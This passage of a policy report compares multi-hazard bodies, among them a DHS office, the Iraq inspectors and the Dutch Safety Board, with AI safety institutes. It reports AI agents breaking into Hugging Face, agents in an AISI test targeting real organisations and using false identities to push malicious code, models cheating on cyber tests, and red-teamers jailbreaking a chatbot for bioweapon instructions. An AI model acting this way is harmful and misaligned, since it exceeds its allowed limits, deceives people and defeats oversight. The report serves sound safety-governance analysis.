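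Their explanation was also incomplete. OpenAI limited the investigation to a period ending on 13 July and could remove confidential information from the published version. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had responded. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A national board that investigates accidents in many sectors might have stronger powers to demand evidence, but it would still need these researchers or others like them to interpret it.

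| Task | Who did it | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Ordinary security |
| Replace credentials and rebuild machines | Both companies | Ordinary security |
| Reconstruct thousands of events | Hugging Face | Security, and practical skill with AI tools |
| Connect the two investigations | Both companies | Ordinary security |
| Judge what the agents' message board meant | OpenAI, late | AI agents |
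| Find and stop related models | OpenAI | How OpenAI built its models |
| Explain the agents' reasoning | METR and Redwood | AI agents |
| Trace the behaviour to its training | OpenAI; outside METR and Redwood's scope | AI training |

Most of the urgent work in the table was ordinary security, and much of the work that needed AI knowledge could wait a few days. The message board is the important exception, because understanding it in early July might have prevented the attack.

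OpenAI has since begun sending alerts about agents' behaviour to researchers as well as security staff. It says its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, although it is easier to catch an incident one has already studied. If the people on call can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

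This rule could be useful to a joint body because it lets someone stop an experiment before anyone understands what is happening. A duty officer with little knowledge of AI could follow it and leave the explanation to specialists. It works well for AI tests because pausing one by mistake costs a company some time and money. Evacuating a city or closing a border by mistake could do great harm, so the officer would need a specialist's advice much sooner for a suspected radiation leak or outbreak.

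## What happened when governments put several hazards in one organisation?

A duty officer in a joint body covering several hazards would at least have colleagues who knew each one. The US government had something like this from 2017 to 2026, when one office in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. That office is the closest thing to a trial of a joint body, though it served one country and AI was never one of its main responsibilities. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq and the Dutch accident investigation board combined hazards in other ways, with better results.

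### Why DHS merged its offices

Before the merger, DHS had a Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, which bought radiation detectors and helped cities use them, and an Office of Health Affairs, which dealt with biological and chemical threats. In 2013 Congress told DHS to review this work and consider combining some of it. DHS proposed a merger in June 2015, partly to give outsiders one office to approach.

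GAO's *Homeland Security* (2016) found that DHS had not compared the benefits of merging with the costs, had not fully assessed what problems the merger might cause, and had consulted few people outside the department. GAO recommended that DHS address all three. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2017) reports that DHS declined, saying that further analysis would be redundant because it had already discussed these questions with Congress and decided to merge.

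As a result, nobody knew whether the merger would produce economies of scope, and the budgets don't show whether it did. In the two offices' last year, DHS requested about $441 million for them, with about $330 million for the nuclear office and $111 million for the health office. In fiscal 2021 the merged office received about $402 million, 9% less. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the first is a request and the second is what Congress provided, some of the health office's work went elsewhere, and the merged office took on new tasks.

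The stated aim was to transfer the nuclear office's general method to chemical and biological threats. The office assessed threats, looked for gaps in the country's ability to detect them, bought equipment and trained police and border officers to use it.

The equipment was harder to transfer. When a radiation monitor at a port sounds an alarm, an officer can check the lorry on the spot with a handheld device. BioWatch, which is meant to detect germs released into the air, draws air through filters in more than 30 areas, and local staff collect the filters by hand and take them to a laboratory. The merged office hoped to replace this system with sensors that monitor the air, but pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce a signal much like a biological agent's.

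Radiation monitors also give false alarms for fertiliser, granite and ceramics, which are all naturally slightly radioactive. An expert in radiation detection would know that making any detector more sensitive usually produces more false alarms, but would not know how to tell anthrax from pollen.

In 2016 Congress barred DHS from spending money on a combined office without congressional approval. In October 2017 the acting secretary announced that she would reorganise the department herself, using a power in its founding law, and the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office opened that December. Two days later a subcommittee held a hearing, published as *Examining the Department of Homeland Security's Efforts to Counter Weapons* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2018). Donald Payne, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that only one of the affected offices had a permanent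 leader, and said that in 2015 officials could not name concrete benefits of merging. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said he had never received a satisfying answer about what problems the merger would solve, or how.

Both had raised these doubts about the Obama administration's plan as well as the Trump administration's, so their objections were not simply partisan. Congress nevertheless authorised the office by law in December 2018.

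### What happened to the staff and their work

The government surveys its employees every year and calculates an engagement score, which measures whether working conditions encourage people to be committed to their jobs. In 2019 the new office scored 37.6, according to GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022). This was the lowest score in DHS, where the others ranged from 57.1 to 76.0. The office also ranked last of 403 parts of the federal government as a place to work. About 83% of its staff answered the survey, so a few unhappy people could not have produced these results.

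One of the two main reasons staff gave was a clash of professional cultures. The nuclear office had worked mostly with physicists and law enforcement to detect and prevent attacks, while the health office had worked with public health officials to prepare for and respond to them. Some employees couldn't see how their work fitted together. Former health office staff told GAO that the nuclear office's leaders had largely absorbed them and that they couldn't get their best practices adopted.

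The other reason was turnover in the office's leadership. It had three assistant secretaries in a little over three years, and staff said each had a different idea of what the office should do. That could happen to any organisation, whether or not it handles several hazards.

Pooling caused the culture clash, but the clash may not have had to be so severe. GAO had warned in 2016 that morale already differed between the offices. DHS followed some of GAO's advice on mergers. There were at least 17 working groups on the transition, and DHS required every employee to join at least one. Yet staff later described the merger as imposed from above and badly managed. Both accounts can be true, because people can sit on a working group without having any influence over the decision.

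The following year's survey was much better:

| Statement (paraphrased) | Agreed in 2019 | Agreed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| I can see what my own job contributes | 45% | 75% |
| The office does what it is meant to do | 28% | 48% |
| Managers encourage different teams to talk to each other | 25% | 54% |
| I greatly respect the people at the top | 14% | 46% |

By then the office had reviewed its legal responsibilities and started meetings where employees explained their work to each other. Some of the improvement may have come from unhappy people leaving and new people arriving, since the 2020 survey went to 174 people instead of 150. Although the office still ranked 403rd out of 411, the improvement suggests that much of the early trouble came from the disruption of merging, which a new joint body would also have to expect if it took over existing teams.

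A more worrying loss was the nuclear office's analysis of gaps in the country's ability to detect nuclear and radioactive material. Officials at the Defense Department and at Customs and Border Protection, the agency that runs the ports of entry, told GAO that no other agency did this analysis and that it helped them decide where to focus. The merged office continued to assess nuclear threats but stopped analysing the gaps because its earlier leaders thought the existing analyses were good enough.

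The gap analysis was part of the method that DHS had wanted to apply to chemical and biological threats, and the merged office dropped it even for nuclear ones. It is hard to say whether pooling was responsible. A separate nuclear office could have done the same, and by 2022 new leaders were reconsidering that decision. But an office that worked only on nuclear detection would probably have been less willing to drop the analysis, because leaders are more likely to see a specialised product as optional when their staff covers four hazards.

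In 2019 the Los Angeles Times interviewed more than 30 current and former employees and contractors, and reported that DHS had quietly dismantled or reduced several counterterrorism programmes, including a red team that tested whether officials could detect hidden nuclear material. Leaders from both parties on the congressional homeland security committees wrote to DHS that the new office might be struggling with its mission, according to HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes*. The reported cuts followed the merger, but that doesn't show that combining hazards required them.

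### What local partners thought

State and local officials were happier with the office than its own staff were. In 12 group discussions that GAO held in 2021, police, fire and public health officials from 15 areas were generally satisfied with the equipment, training and exercises. In all five discussions about BioWatch, officials praised the regional coordinators they worked with. The programme that helps cities detect nuclear material had grown from five areas to 13 since 2019.

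This is good evidence that the office did useful work, but weak evidence that pooling the hazards helped. Officials were praising programmes that the earlier offices had started, each dealing with one kind of threat. GAO held one discussion covering both BioWatch and the nuclear programme, decided they were too different to discuss together, and held separate groups from then on. The specialists seem to have carried on with much the same work in the new office.

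Chemical threats got less attention. Officials from cities in an earlier chemical defence pilot said they had heard nothing from the office since 2018. The pilot had ended in 2015, so the office had no programme to run there, but the officials still wanted its advice. They knew nothing about the department's new chemical defence strategy. For all the threats, local officials said they had lost contact partly because people they used to deal with had left after the merger. The office also blamed the pandemic.

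In eight of the 12 groups, officials wanted the office to bring cities together to compare experience. By September 2021 it had scheduled regular meetings only for its nuclear partners, who were to meet twice a year, although organising meetings is a general skill that a shared office should be good at. A joint body could also serve one hazard's partners better than the others if that hazard brought in most of the money and senior staff.

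### Problems that the merger didn't cause

The most expensive problem GAO examined began before the merger. In 2016 the nuclear office planned to replace some of the radiation monitors at busy ports by 2020, and expected the new ones to cut false alarms by up to 99%. By 2022 the completion date had moved to 2024. Border officials said the new monitors had produced more false alarms than the old ones in recent tests. They estimated that this would add 30 to 40 minutes of checks per monitor each day. For the 216 planned monitors, that comes to 108 to 144 hours a day.

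Border officials thought the monitors performed badly partly because the specification required detecting threats that the officials considered improbable. The office disagreed, and said that the technical basis for the requirements dated from 2015. If so, merging nuclear work with health work had little to do with the problem. The dispute was between the experts who specified the equipment and the officers who had to use it, all working on the same hazard. A joint body would face more disputes of this kind, because its experts would be even further from the people who used their advice.

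GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2021) also describes difficulties in the biological programmes that began before the merger. GAO had reported since 2009 that DHS struggled to define the purpose of those programmes and to find technology that worked. Other failings were recent but came from ordinary bad planning. In 2019, for example, GAO found that proposed changes to the nuclear programme for cities were not based on threats or on what the cities needed.

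The office's legal position was weak too. The 2018 law authorised it for only five years. The House of Representatives voted to renew it in 2023, but the renewal did not become law, and the authority lapsed that December. Congress then kept the office open through annual spending decisions. Experienced specialists may be reluctant to join an office that could close within a year, regardless of which hazards it covers.

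### How the office closed, and the case for keeping it

DHS had begun moving health work out of the office before it closed. Congress allowed DHS to transfer certain functions through the fiscal 2022 spending act, and less than five years after the merger, DHS created a separate Office of Health Security under its chief medical officer.

For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed dismantling the rest. Congress agreed and allowed DHS to transfer the office's work and money to other parts of the department (Congressional Research Service, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*, 2026). By May 2026 the office no longer existed. Coyle, a specialist blogger, reports in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) that its training group went to FEMA and that the radiation monitors and their staff went to the border agency. A coordinator replaced the assistant secretary. Coyle thought these transfers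 made sense but expected the work to lose influence without a senior official in charge of it.

Congress may have closed the office because it thought pooling had failed, but it may also have wanted to save money. The administration had proposed cuts to many other programmes, including preparedness grants to regions and a public warning system. Congress kept funding those two but accepted the closure of this office, which suggests that the office had fewer defenders. Congress was judging one office after about eight difficult years, and it might have treated a better-run one differently.

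Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office from 2023 to 2025, was its most prominent defender. In The Hill's *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, she argued that it cost less than 1% of the DHS budget and that no state could afford to prepare alone for rare attacks with radioactive or biological weapons. She wrote that local officials in Seattle had told her BioWatch committees were the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly. She credited that group with first detecting Covid-19 in the United States. She also wrote that the office coordinated trained teams from as far away as Massachusetts and Florida at the Indianapolis 500 motor race.

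Callahan makes a good case for funding this work, but her examples don't show that one office had to do all of it. BioWatch began in 2003, and its committees could have introduced the same people if the health office had survived. The teams at the race were an example of places sharing responders, as FEMA does with hurricanes, rather than of a nuclear team dealing with germs. The Seattle example does show that people from different professions can benefit from meeting regularly, even when the danger that arrives isn't the one they prepared for.

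Her account also mentions work that did draw on several fields. The office studied how AI could eventually make it easier to develop weapons that had been too complex for groups without a government's resources. In 2024 it led the department's report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which the president had ordered. The report warned that weaknesses in American rules on biological and chemical security could become more dangerous as people used AI more widely. The office was a sensible choice to write it because it had contacts in several fields, but it still consulted national laboratories, universities and AI companies. This was therefore closer to the RAND assessment of six hazards than to a case of nuclear or health staff becoming experts on AI.

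### The inspectors in Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It created one body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), to check the chemical, biological and missile disarmament, and gave the nuclear part to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA already had nuclear inspectors, while no international body had inspectors for biological or chemical weapons.

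UNSCOM organised most inspections around one type of weapon and staffed them with specialists borrowed from governments. Its teams shared the support they all needed, such as helicopters, aerial photographs, communications and an office in Baghdad, and UNSCOM also provided some of these to the IAEA's nuclear teams. Specialists in different weapons could share this support without having to learn each other's jobs.

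The search for Iraq's biological weapons shows how a general method and specialist knowledge can work together. Nuclear inspectors routinely compare how much material a country has acquired with how much it can account for. This method does not work for germs, because they can multiply, but UNSCOM's biologists realised that they could apply it to growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria.

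They established, partly from governments' purchase records, that Iraq had imported roughly 40 tonnes in the late 1980s. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was enough for 200 years. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995, after four years of denials, it admitted producing biological agents.

An accountant could have done the subtraction, but the inspectors needed biologists to think of counting growth medium, to know how much a hospital uses, and to reject Iraq's excuses for the rest. They could use a method much like nuclear accounting in biology only because someone who understood biology found the right thing to count.

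A serious weakness of UNSCOM was that governments chose and paid many of its inspectors. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. In early 1999, newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq, and UNSCOM's reputation never recovered.

The Security Council replaced it in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff worked for the UN. Iraq refused to let the new inspectors in for almost three years. UNMOVIC used the time to train a roster of several hundred experts from many countries, most of whom kept their ordinary jobs. A general course covered inspection methods, Iraq's past weapons programmes, the inspectors' legal rights and Iraqi culture, and specialists then took courses in their own subjects. The inspectors had separate biological, chemical and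 missile teams, and a multidisciplinary team for sites that didn't fit just one category.

This arrangement passed a demanding test in Iraq in 2002 and 2003. The Security Council ordered new inspections on 8 November 2002, and they began on 27 November. The inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left in March 2003. After asking a panel of outside missile experts to check the calculations, they concluded that one type of Iraqi missile could fly further than 150 kilometres, and they supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. They reported no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but didn't declare Iraq free of them because many questions about its past programmes remained open.

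The American-led investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles either. Their findings are the best available evaluation of the inspectors, who had been much closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies, partly because they could enter buildings that analysts had seen only in photographs. The result shows that one organisation can manage teams for several hazards without lowering the quality of their work, at least when each team keeps its own specialists, but it doesn't show that combining three kinds of weapon made the inspections more accurate.

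Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, is the clearest example of transfer. He was a lawyer and diplomat who had headed the IAEA for 16 years before he took charge of biological, chemical and missile inspections. He brought experience of negotiating access, managing inspectors and reporting carefully to governments, and could rely on his teams for the science. In 2006, an international commission chaired by Blix recommended that the Security Council keep a small permanent unit of this kind, but the Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007.

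The UN continued to use the roster idea after UNMOVIC closed. When it investigated chemical attacks in Syria in 2013, it appointed a former UNSCOM inspector, Åke Sellström, to lead a team of experts from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the World Health Organization. The UN had no permanent team for such investigations, so it borrowed chemists and doctors who were already doing related work.

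### One board for many kinds of accident

The Dutch Safety Board began work in February 2005. An explosion at a fireworks warehouse in Enschede had killed 23 people in 2000, and a fire in a café in Volendam had killed 14 a few months later. The Netherlands already had a board for transport accidents, but disasters like these fell outside its scope. The new board could investigate accidents in almost any sector, including aviation, industry, healthcare and defence.

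The board's own investigators use common methods in every sector. They work out the order of events, interview the people involved, look for underlying causes and recommend changes. Some also specialise in a sector such as aviation. For a large case the board hires outside experts, and it usually asks a committee of specialists to comment on the work. Its investigators have the same legal powers in every case. The law also limits the use of the board's findings and witnesses' statements in court so that people can speak openly, a protection that should be as useful after a laboratory leak as after a plane crash.

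The investigation of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which was shot down over Ukraine in 2014 with 298 people on board, shows how the board works with specialists. The board had investigators experienced in air accidents but needed more expertise on missile warheads, so Dutch research institutes examined the damage and modelled the explosion. After 15 months the board concluded that a warhead from a Buk surface-to-air missile had brought the plane down. In 2022 a Dutch court that had also considered other evidence reached the same conclusion. Russia and the missile's manufacturer disputed parts of this account, but the court's agreement is a useful outside check on the board's work.

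The board has also investigated subjects much closer to a joint body's work. In 2018 it reported on how the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany cooperated over nuclear power stations near their borders. In 2021 it examined a flaw in widely used software that had left Dutch organisations open to hackers. From 2022 to 2023 it published three reports on the Dutch response to Covid-19. The first criticised the government for paying too little attention to nursing homes early in the pandemic.

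The board moved from plane crashes to pandemics partly by asking questions that its investigators already knew how to answer. Its Covid-19 reports were mainly about how officials made decisions, and its nuclear report was about cooperation between governments rather than reactor physics. The expertise therefore transferred less far than the change of hazard suggests. This is a sensible way to use generalists, but it would not have helped much if the main question had been where the virus came from.

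There is no clear evidence that one board investigates better than several would. Britain's separate branches for air, rail and marine accidents are well respected. A fair comparison would have to account for differences in the accidents, the budgets and governments' willingness to act on recommendations. The Dutch board's record mainly shows that a country can make a shared board work for two decades.

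### What they shared and what they kept separate

| | US office | UNMOVIC | Dutch Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Policy, buying equipment, training, monitoring disease | Inspecting sites | Investigating accidents |
| What the hazards shared | Leaders, budget, administration | Transport, legal powers, basic training | Investigators, methods, legal powers |
| Where specialist knowledge came from | Staff of separate programmes | Separate teams and a roster | Staff and hired experts |
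| How people stayed in practice | Exercises and routine monitoring | Jobs outside the UN | Frequent smaller accidents |

Basic training, transport, legal powers and methods of gathering evidence seem to have worked across hazards. Leadership by someone who understood the job but not every science involved seems to have worked too. Technical judgement didn't transfer in the same way, and both UNMOVIC and the Dutch board sought it from outside their own organisations when they needed it.

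Both also kept their responders from sitting idle. UNMOVIC's experts spent most of the year working in their own fields, so the UN didn't have to pay them full-time to wait. The Dutch board's investigators practise on accidents that happen every year. A joint body could copy UNMOVIC's roster for almost any hazard. The Dutch approach would be harder to copy, because it depends on smaller events having something in common with the catastrophe. Laboratory accidents and computer break-ins may be close enough to be useful practice, but nuclear war has no smaller equivalent for investigators to practise on.

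The most important difference between these organisations may be the range of work each did. UNMOVIC and the Dutch board each did one kind of work on several hazards, so a biologist and a missile engineer had the same purpose and followed the same rules of evidence. The American office dealt with a single category of hazard, but its work ranged from buying detectors to tracking epidemics. Some of its staff couldn't see how their jobs were connected, and the connection may have been weak.

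Three organisations are too few to prove this, and they differed in many other ways. UNMOVIC had a single country to inspect and strong backing from the Security Council, and neither it nor the Dutch board had to merge two unwilling offices. But the way DHS divided its office fits the pattern. FEMA already ran much of the department's training and the border agency already operated the radiation monitors, so DHS gave each the part of the office's work that matched its existing job.

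## How do AI institutes divide work between generalists and specialists?

Like UNMOVIC, the government institutes that test advanced AI systems do one kind of work on several hazards. They examine whether a system could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might evade its operators' control. One of the largest is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023.

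According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and no regulatory power. Its main subjects are cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. It studies them only where AI is involved, so it covers much less than a joint body would.

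### Separate teams

AISI has separate teams for chemistry and biology, for computer security and for red-teaming. The Chem-Bio team has the widest mix of backgrounds. AISI's job notice *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* lists virologists, bacteriologists, biosecurity experts, behavioural scientists and long-standing policy specialists, who work with machine-learning researchers, software engineers and "talented generalists".

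Some of the team's questions need several of these people working together. In October 2026 AISI published a Chem-Bio study of whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection. A software engineer can tell whether a rebuilt tool runs, but only someone who knows biology can judge whether its results are good enough to be dangerous.

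AISI's Red Team divides its work by how an AI system might fail. The institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open invitation to job applicants, describes three sub-teams. The Misuse team tries to get past the safeguards that stop a system from helping criminals. The Alignment team looks for systems that deceive people or sabotage research, and the Control team tests the measures meant to stop a system from doing harm. The sub-teams share methods and tools, and none specialises in a single hazard.

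The skill of getting past safeguards seems to transfer very well between hazards. The New York Times watched four of AISI's AI experts use an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. The Red Team had also recently gotten hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team's leader is a computer scientist, and he doesn't need to know much biology to get a chatbot to discuss it. Judging whether the weapon instructions would work takes specialists like the bacteriologists on the Chem-Bio team.

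### How much biology does each job require?

AISI's job notices suggest where it thinks it needs specialists. The table compares the engineering lead with two other posts in the same team, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* and *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*.

| Job in the Chem-Bio team | Main requirements | Only an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | Machine learning, computational biology, direct experience with biological AI models | Specialist knowledge of a field such as virology or immunology |
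| Engineering lead | Building complex software, leading technical work | Computational biology, scientific software |
| Technical programme manager | Managing research programmes, fluency in advanced AI | Experience in biosecurity, life sciences or public health |

An engineer or manager could join this team from quite a different field. But AISI wants the manager to understand technical work well enough to challenge researchers about it, so the role isn't purely generalist.

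Even the research scientist doesn't need to have grown a virus, and can check a model's predictions using published experiments, expert reviewers and outside laboratories.

Security clearance may restrict staff sharing between teams as much as gaps in knowledge do. The Chem-Bio team's engineering lead must be a UK national, and its research scientist must pass Developed Vetting, a security check that typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK. The Red Team, by contrast, may be able to hire people of any nationality, and its leader is American. A Red Team engineer who knew enough to help the Chem-Bio team might still not be allowed to see its most sensitive work. An international body would find sharing staff harder, because governments would have to trust people vetted by other countries.

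### What the teams share

The teams can use much of the same software. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, a program that gives an AI model questions or tasks, lets it use tools and scores the results. It can run a biology quiz or a hacking exercise, but specialists have to write the questions and decide what counts as a good answer. AISI has since released tools that help its testers follow what an AI agent did during a long task.

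One of its newer tools, optstop, decides when a test has run for long enough. If a model succeeds in a proportion *p* of *n* independent attempts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Whether a test covers virology or hacking, 100 attempts give an estimated success rate with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points if the model succeeds half the time, and about 4 if it succeeds 5% of the time. More attempts would improve the first estimate more than the second, and optstop puts more computing into tests where the uncertainty is still high.

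AISI's teams share only some of their engineering. The Chem-Bio team is building its own engineering group, whose leader is supposed to use AISI's common infrastructure where it fits, build special tools where it doesn't, and extend the team's access to secure computers for classified work.

Contacts with AI developers are probably the most valuable thing the teams share. Three teams negotiating separately with five developers would need 15 agreements, while a single institute needs only five. In 2025 AISI thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for giving it in-depth access to their models, including non-public tools and safeguard details. Anyone testing those safeguards could use that access, whichever hazard they studied.

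Sharing access also means every team can lose it at once. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access for testing. Later that month, according to Politico, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold other new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it hadn't lost all access.

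AISI's access to new models seems to have improved since then. On 12 October a British minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name them all. AISI's virologists and hackers can do little with a new model unless its developer lets them test it.

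### Borrowing specialists from other agencies

AISI's American counterpart has relied more on other agencies. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The New York Times puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million, compared with £360 million for AISI, though the British figure appears to cover several years.

In November 2024 the US institute set up a task force on AI and national security. The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments joined it, along with the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories. The institute chaired the task force and contributed knowledge of AI testing, while the other members had experts on nuclear, biological and cyber threats. This arrangement lets a small office cover hazards that it could not afford to hire its own staff for.

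CAISI also has specialists. In 2025 a team skilled in both ordinary computer security and AI-agent security tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two weaknesses that at first looked useless to an attacker. When the team combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. Experts in only one of these fields might have dismissed the weaknesses. This is a good argument for mixed teams, but the two fields are closely related and the experts were all examining the same product.

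An office that borrows experts from more powerful agencies may lose its work to those agencies. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they carried out a new executive order that gave security officials a bigger role, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed sources told reporters that some officials thought the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. CAISI continued to test models internally.

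The office still existed in October but had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order had directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The office was still working with other agencies, and that month it published advice on AI incidents with the National Security Agency and the federal cyber security agency, both of which had taken part in the 2024 task force.

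### The nuclear specialists who stayed where they were

Most knowledge of how to design a nuclear weapon is secret, so an AI company can't simply hire someone to test its chatbot on the subject. Starting in 2024, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA's specialists tested Anthropic's models in a classified environment.

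They then helped Anthropic build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate an interest in making weapons from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, in a form it could share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and invented hundreds of test conversations, and NNSA compared the classifier's labels with its own. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had labeled about 96% of conversations correctly in early tests.

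Real conversations were harder to sort than invented ones. The classifier flagged some harmless discussions of events in the Middle East, and Anthropic caught these mistakes with a further check that looked at flagged conversations together. For this, Anthropic needed its knowledge of how people use chatbots, which NNSA lacked.

Neither side had to learn the other's job or reveal its secrets, and nobody changed employers. A joint body could make the same arrangement with nuclear agencies. But it works best for knowledge that specialists can put on a list, such as warning signs. When a model produces something the specialists never thought of, the list is little help and someone has to consult them again.

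### Buying expertise by the lot

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises companies that make general-purpose AI models, has sought some of its expertise from outside contractors. In July 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, divided into six lots. Five lots each covered one type of risk: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control over AI systems, harmful manipulation, and wider risks to society. The sixth was for software to run tests on AI agents.

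This division resembles AISI's, with specialists for each kind of risk and shared software. It also puts four very different kinds of weapon into one lot. The winning bidder needs both a virologist and a nuclear engineer, or partners who employ them, so the AI Office has left its contractors to work out how to combine these hazards.

Contracts let the AI Office buy scarce skills without keeping them on staff, and change suppliers if the risks change. But the office still needs enough in-house knowledge to judge the contractors' work. Contractors who work on only one risk could also miss a danger that combines two, such as an AI agent that breaks into a biological laboratory's computers.

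### Did containment practice carry over?

AISI's work can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, it gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It let them use the internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyber attacks so that it could see everything they were capable of. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of the agents targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

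AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

People who work with dangerous germs or nuclear material have long experience of containing them. The table compares some of their usual practices with AISI's July tests and the changes AISI promised afterwards.

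| Usual practice in other dangerous work | AISI's hacking tests in July | Promised change |
|---|---|---|
| Use barriers that hold whatever the contents do | Agents had open internet access, though none broke into AISI's own systems | Finer limits on internet access |
| Reassess the risk when the material becomes more dangerous | AISI relied on a judgement it had made about earlier models | Staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default |
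| Watch for trouble while the work is going on | General security monitoring noticed unusual data transfers after the agents had acted | Monitoring that can block an action as it happens |
| Check the set-up before starting | Some instructions wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution | More checks that each task is solvable as intended |

By this comparison, AISI had carried over only part of the practice. It isolated its own systems, and it stopped the tests within about an hour of its security staff raising the alarm. But it had no barrier between the agents and the public, and it was slow to reconsider the risk as models improved.

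The missing practice, fine-grained network controls, had little to do with biology or nuclear physics, and AISI already used it in all its other tests. On 16 July, Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in by AI agents. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI had published a finding that models cheated in every one of its cyber tests. AISI staff therefore had the method and several warnings without needing an expert from another hazard.

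AISI also had a reason to give the agents internet access despite the risk: a hacking test without it may underestimate what a real attacker could do. A laboratory, by contrast, can find out whether a virus is dangerous without breaking containment. Network controls could have let the agents download the tools they needed and blocked almost everything else, but designing them takes a security engineer.

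An outsider might still have helped by asking the right question, as the organisers of the Spiez conference did with the drug company. A biosafety officer who saw that AISI was testing a more capable model would probably have asked whether the old containment was still good enough. The Chem-Bio team's virologists and bacteriologists had presumably worked under biosafety rules, but they were in a different team.

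Someone used to dangerous experiments might also have suggested a small trial in a fully closed network. If Mythos 5 misbehaved in one run out of five, and the runs were independent, ten trial runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing it. The real chance is less certain, because some agents in the July tests reused what earlier ones had left on the internet, and a model might behave differently in a closed network. Even so, AISI later found a simulation useful. In September, its Red Team reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

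AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made the three changes it promised, to internet access, monitoring and test design, and could resume most of its testing. AISI had help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer security specialists, whose chief technology officer had warned that detecting an incident after the fact would not be enough. A separate inquiry by AISI (2026) examined why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, which is a question for AI researchers rather than the engineers who build the barriers.

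The American advice of October 2026 borrows more clearly from older practice. The three agencies started from the government's standard guidance on computer security incidents and kept familiar stages such as detection, response and recovery. They also recommended drills and a definition of near misses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) points out that the computer system is the target in an ordinary incident, while the AI system is the source of the harm in the new kind. The agencies don't include cases where an outsider tricked the agent into the action. Most of the general method survived, but people who understood AI agents had to change its assumption that the system is the target.

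Britain is also asking AISI, the NCSC and a government ministry to work together on ways to contain such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. None of the three has to take over the others' work.

### Many hazards or one technology?

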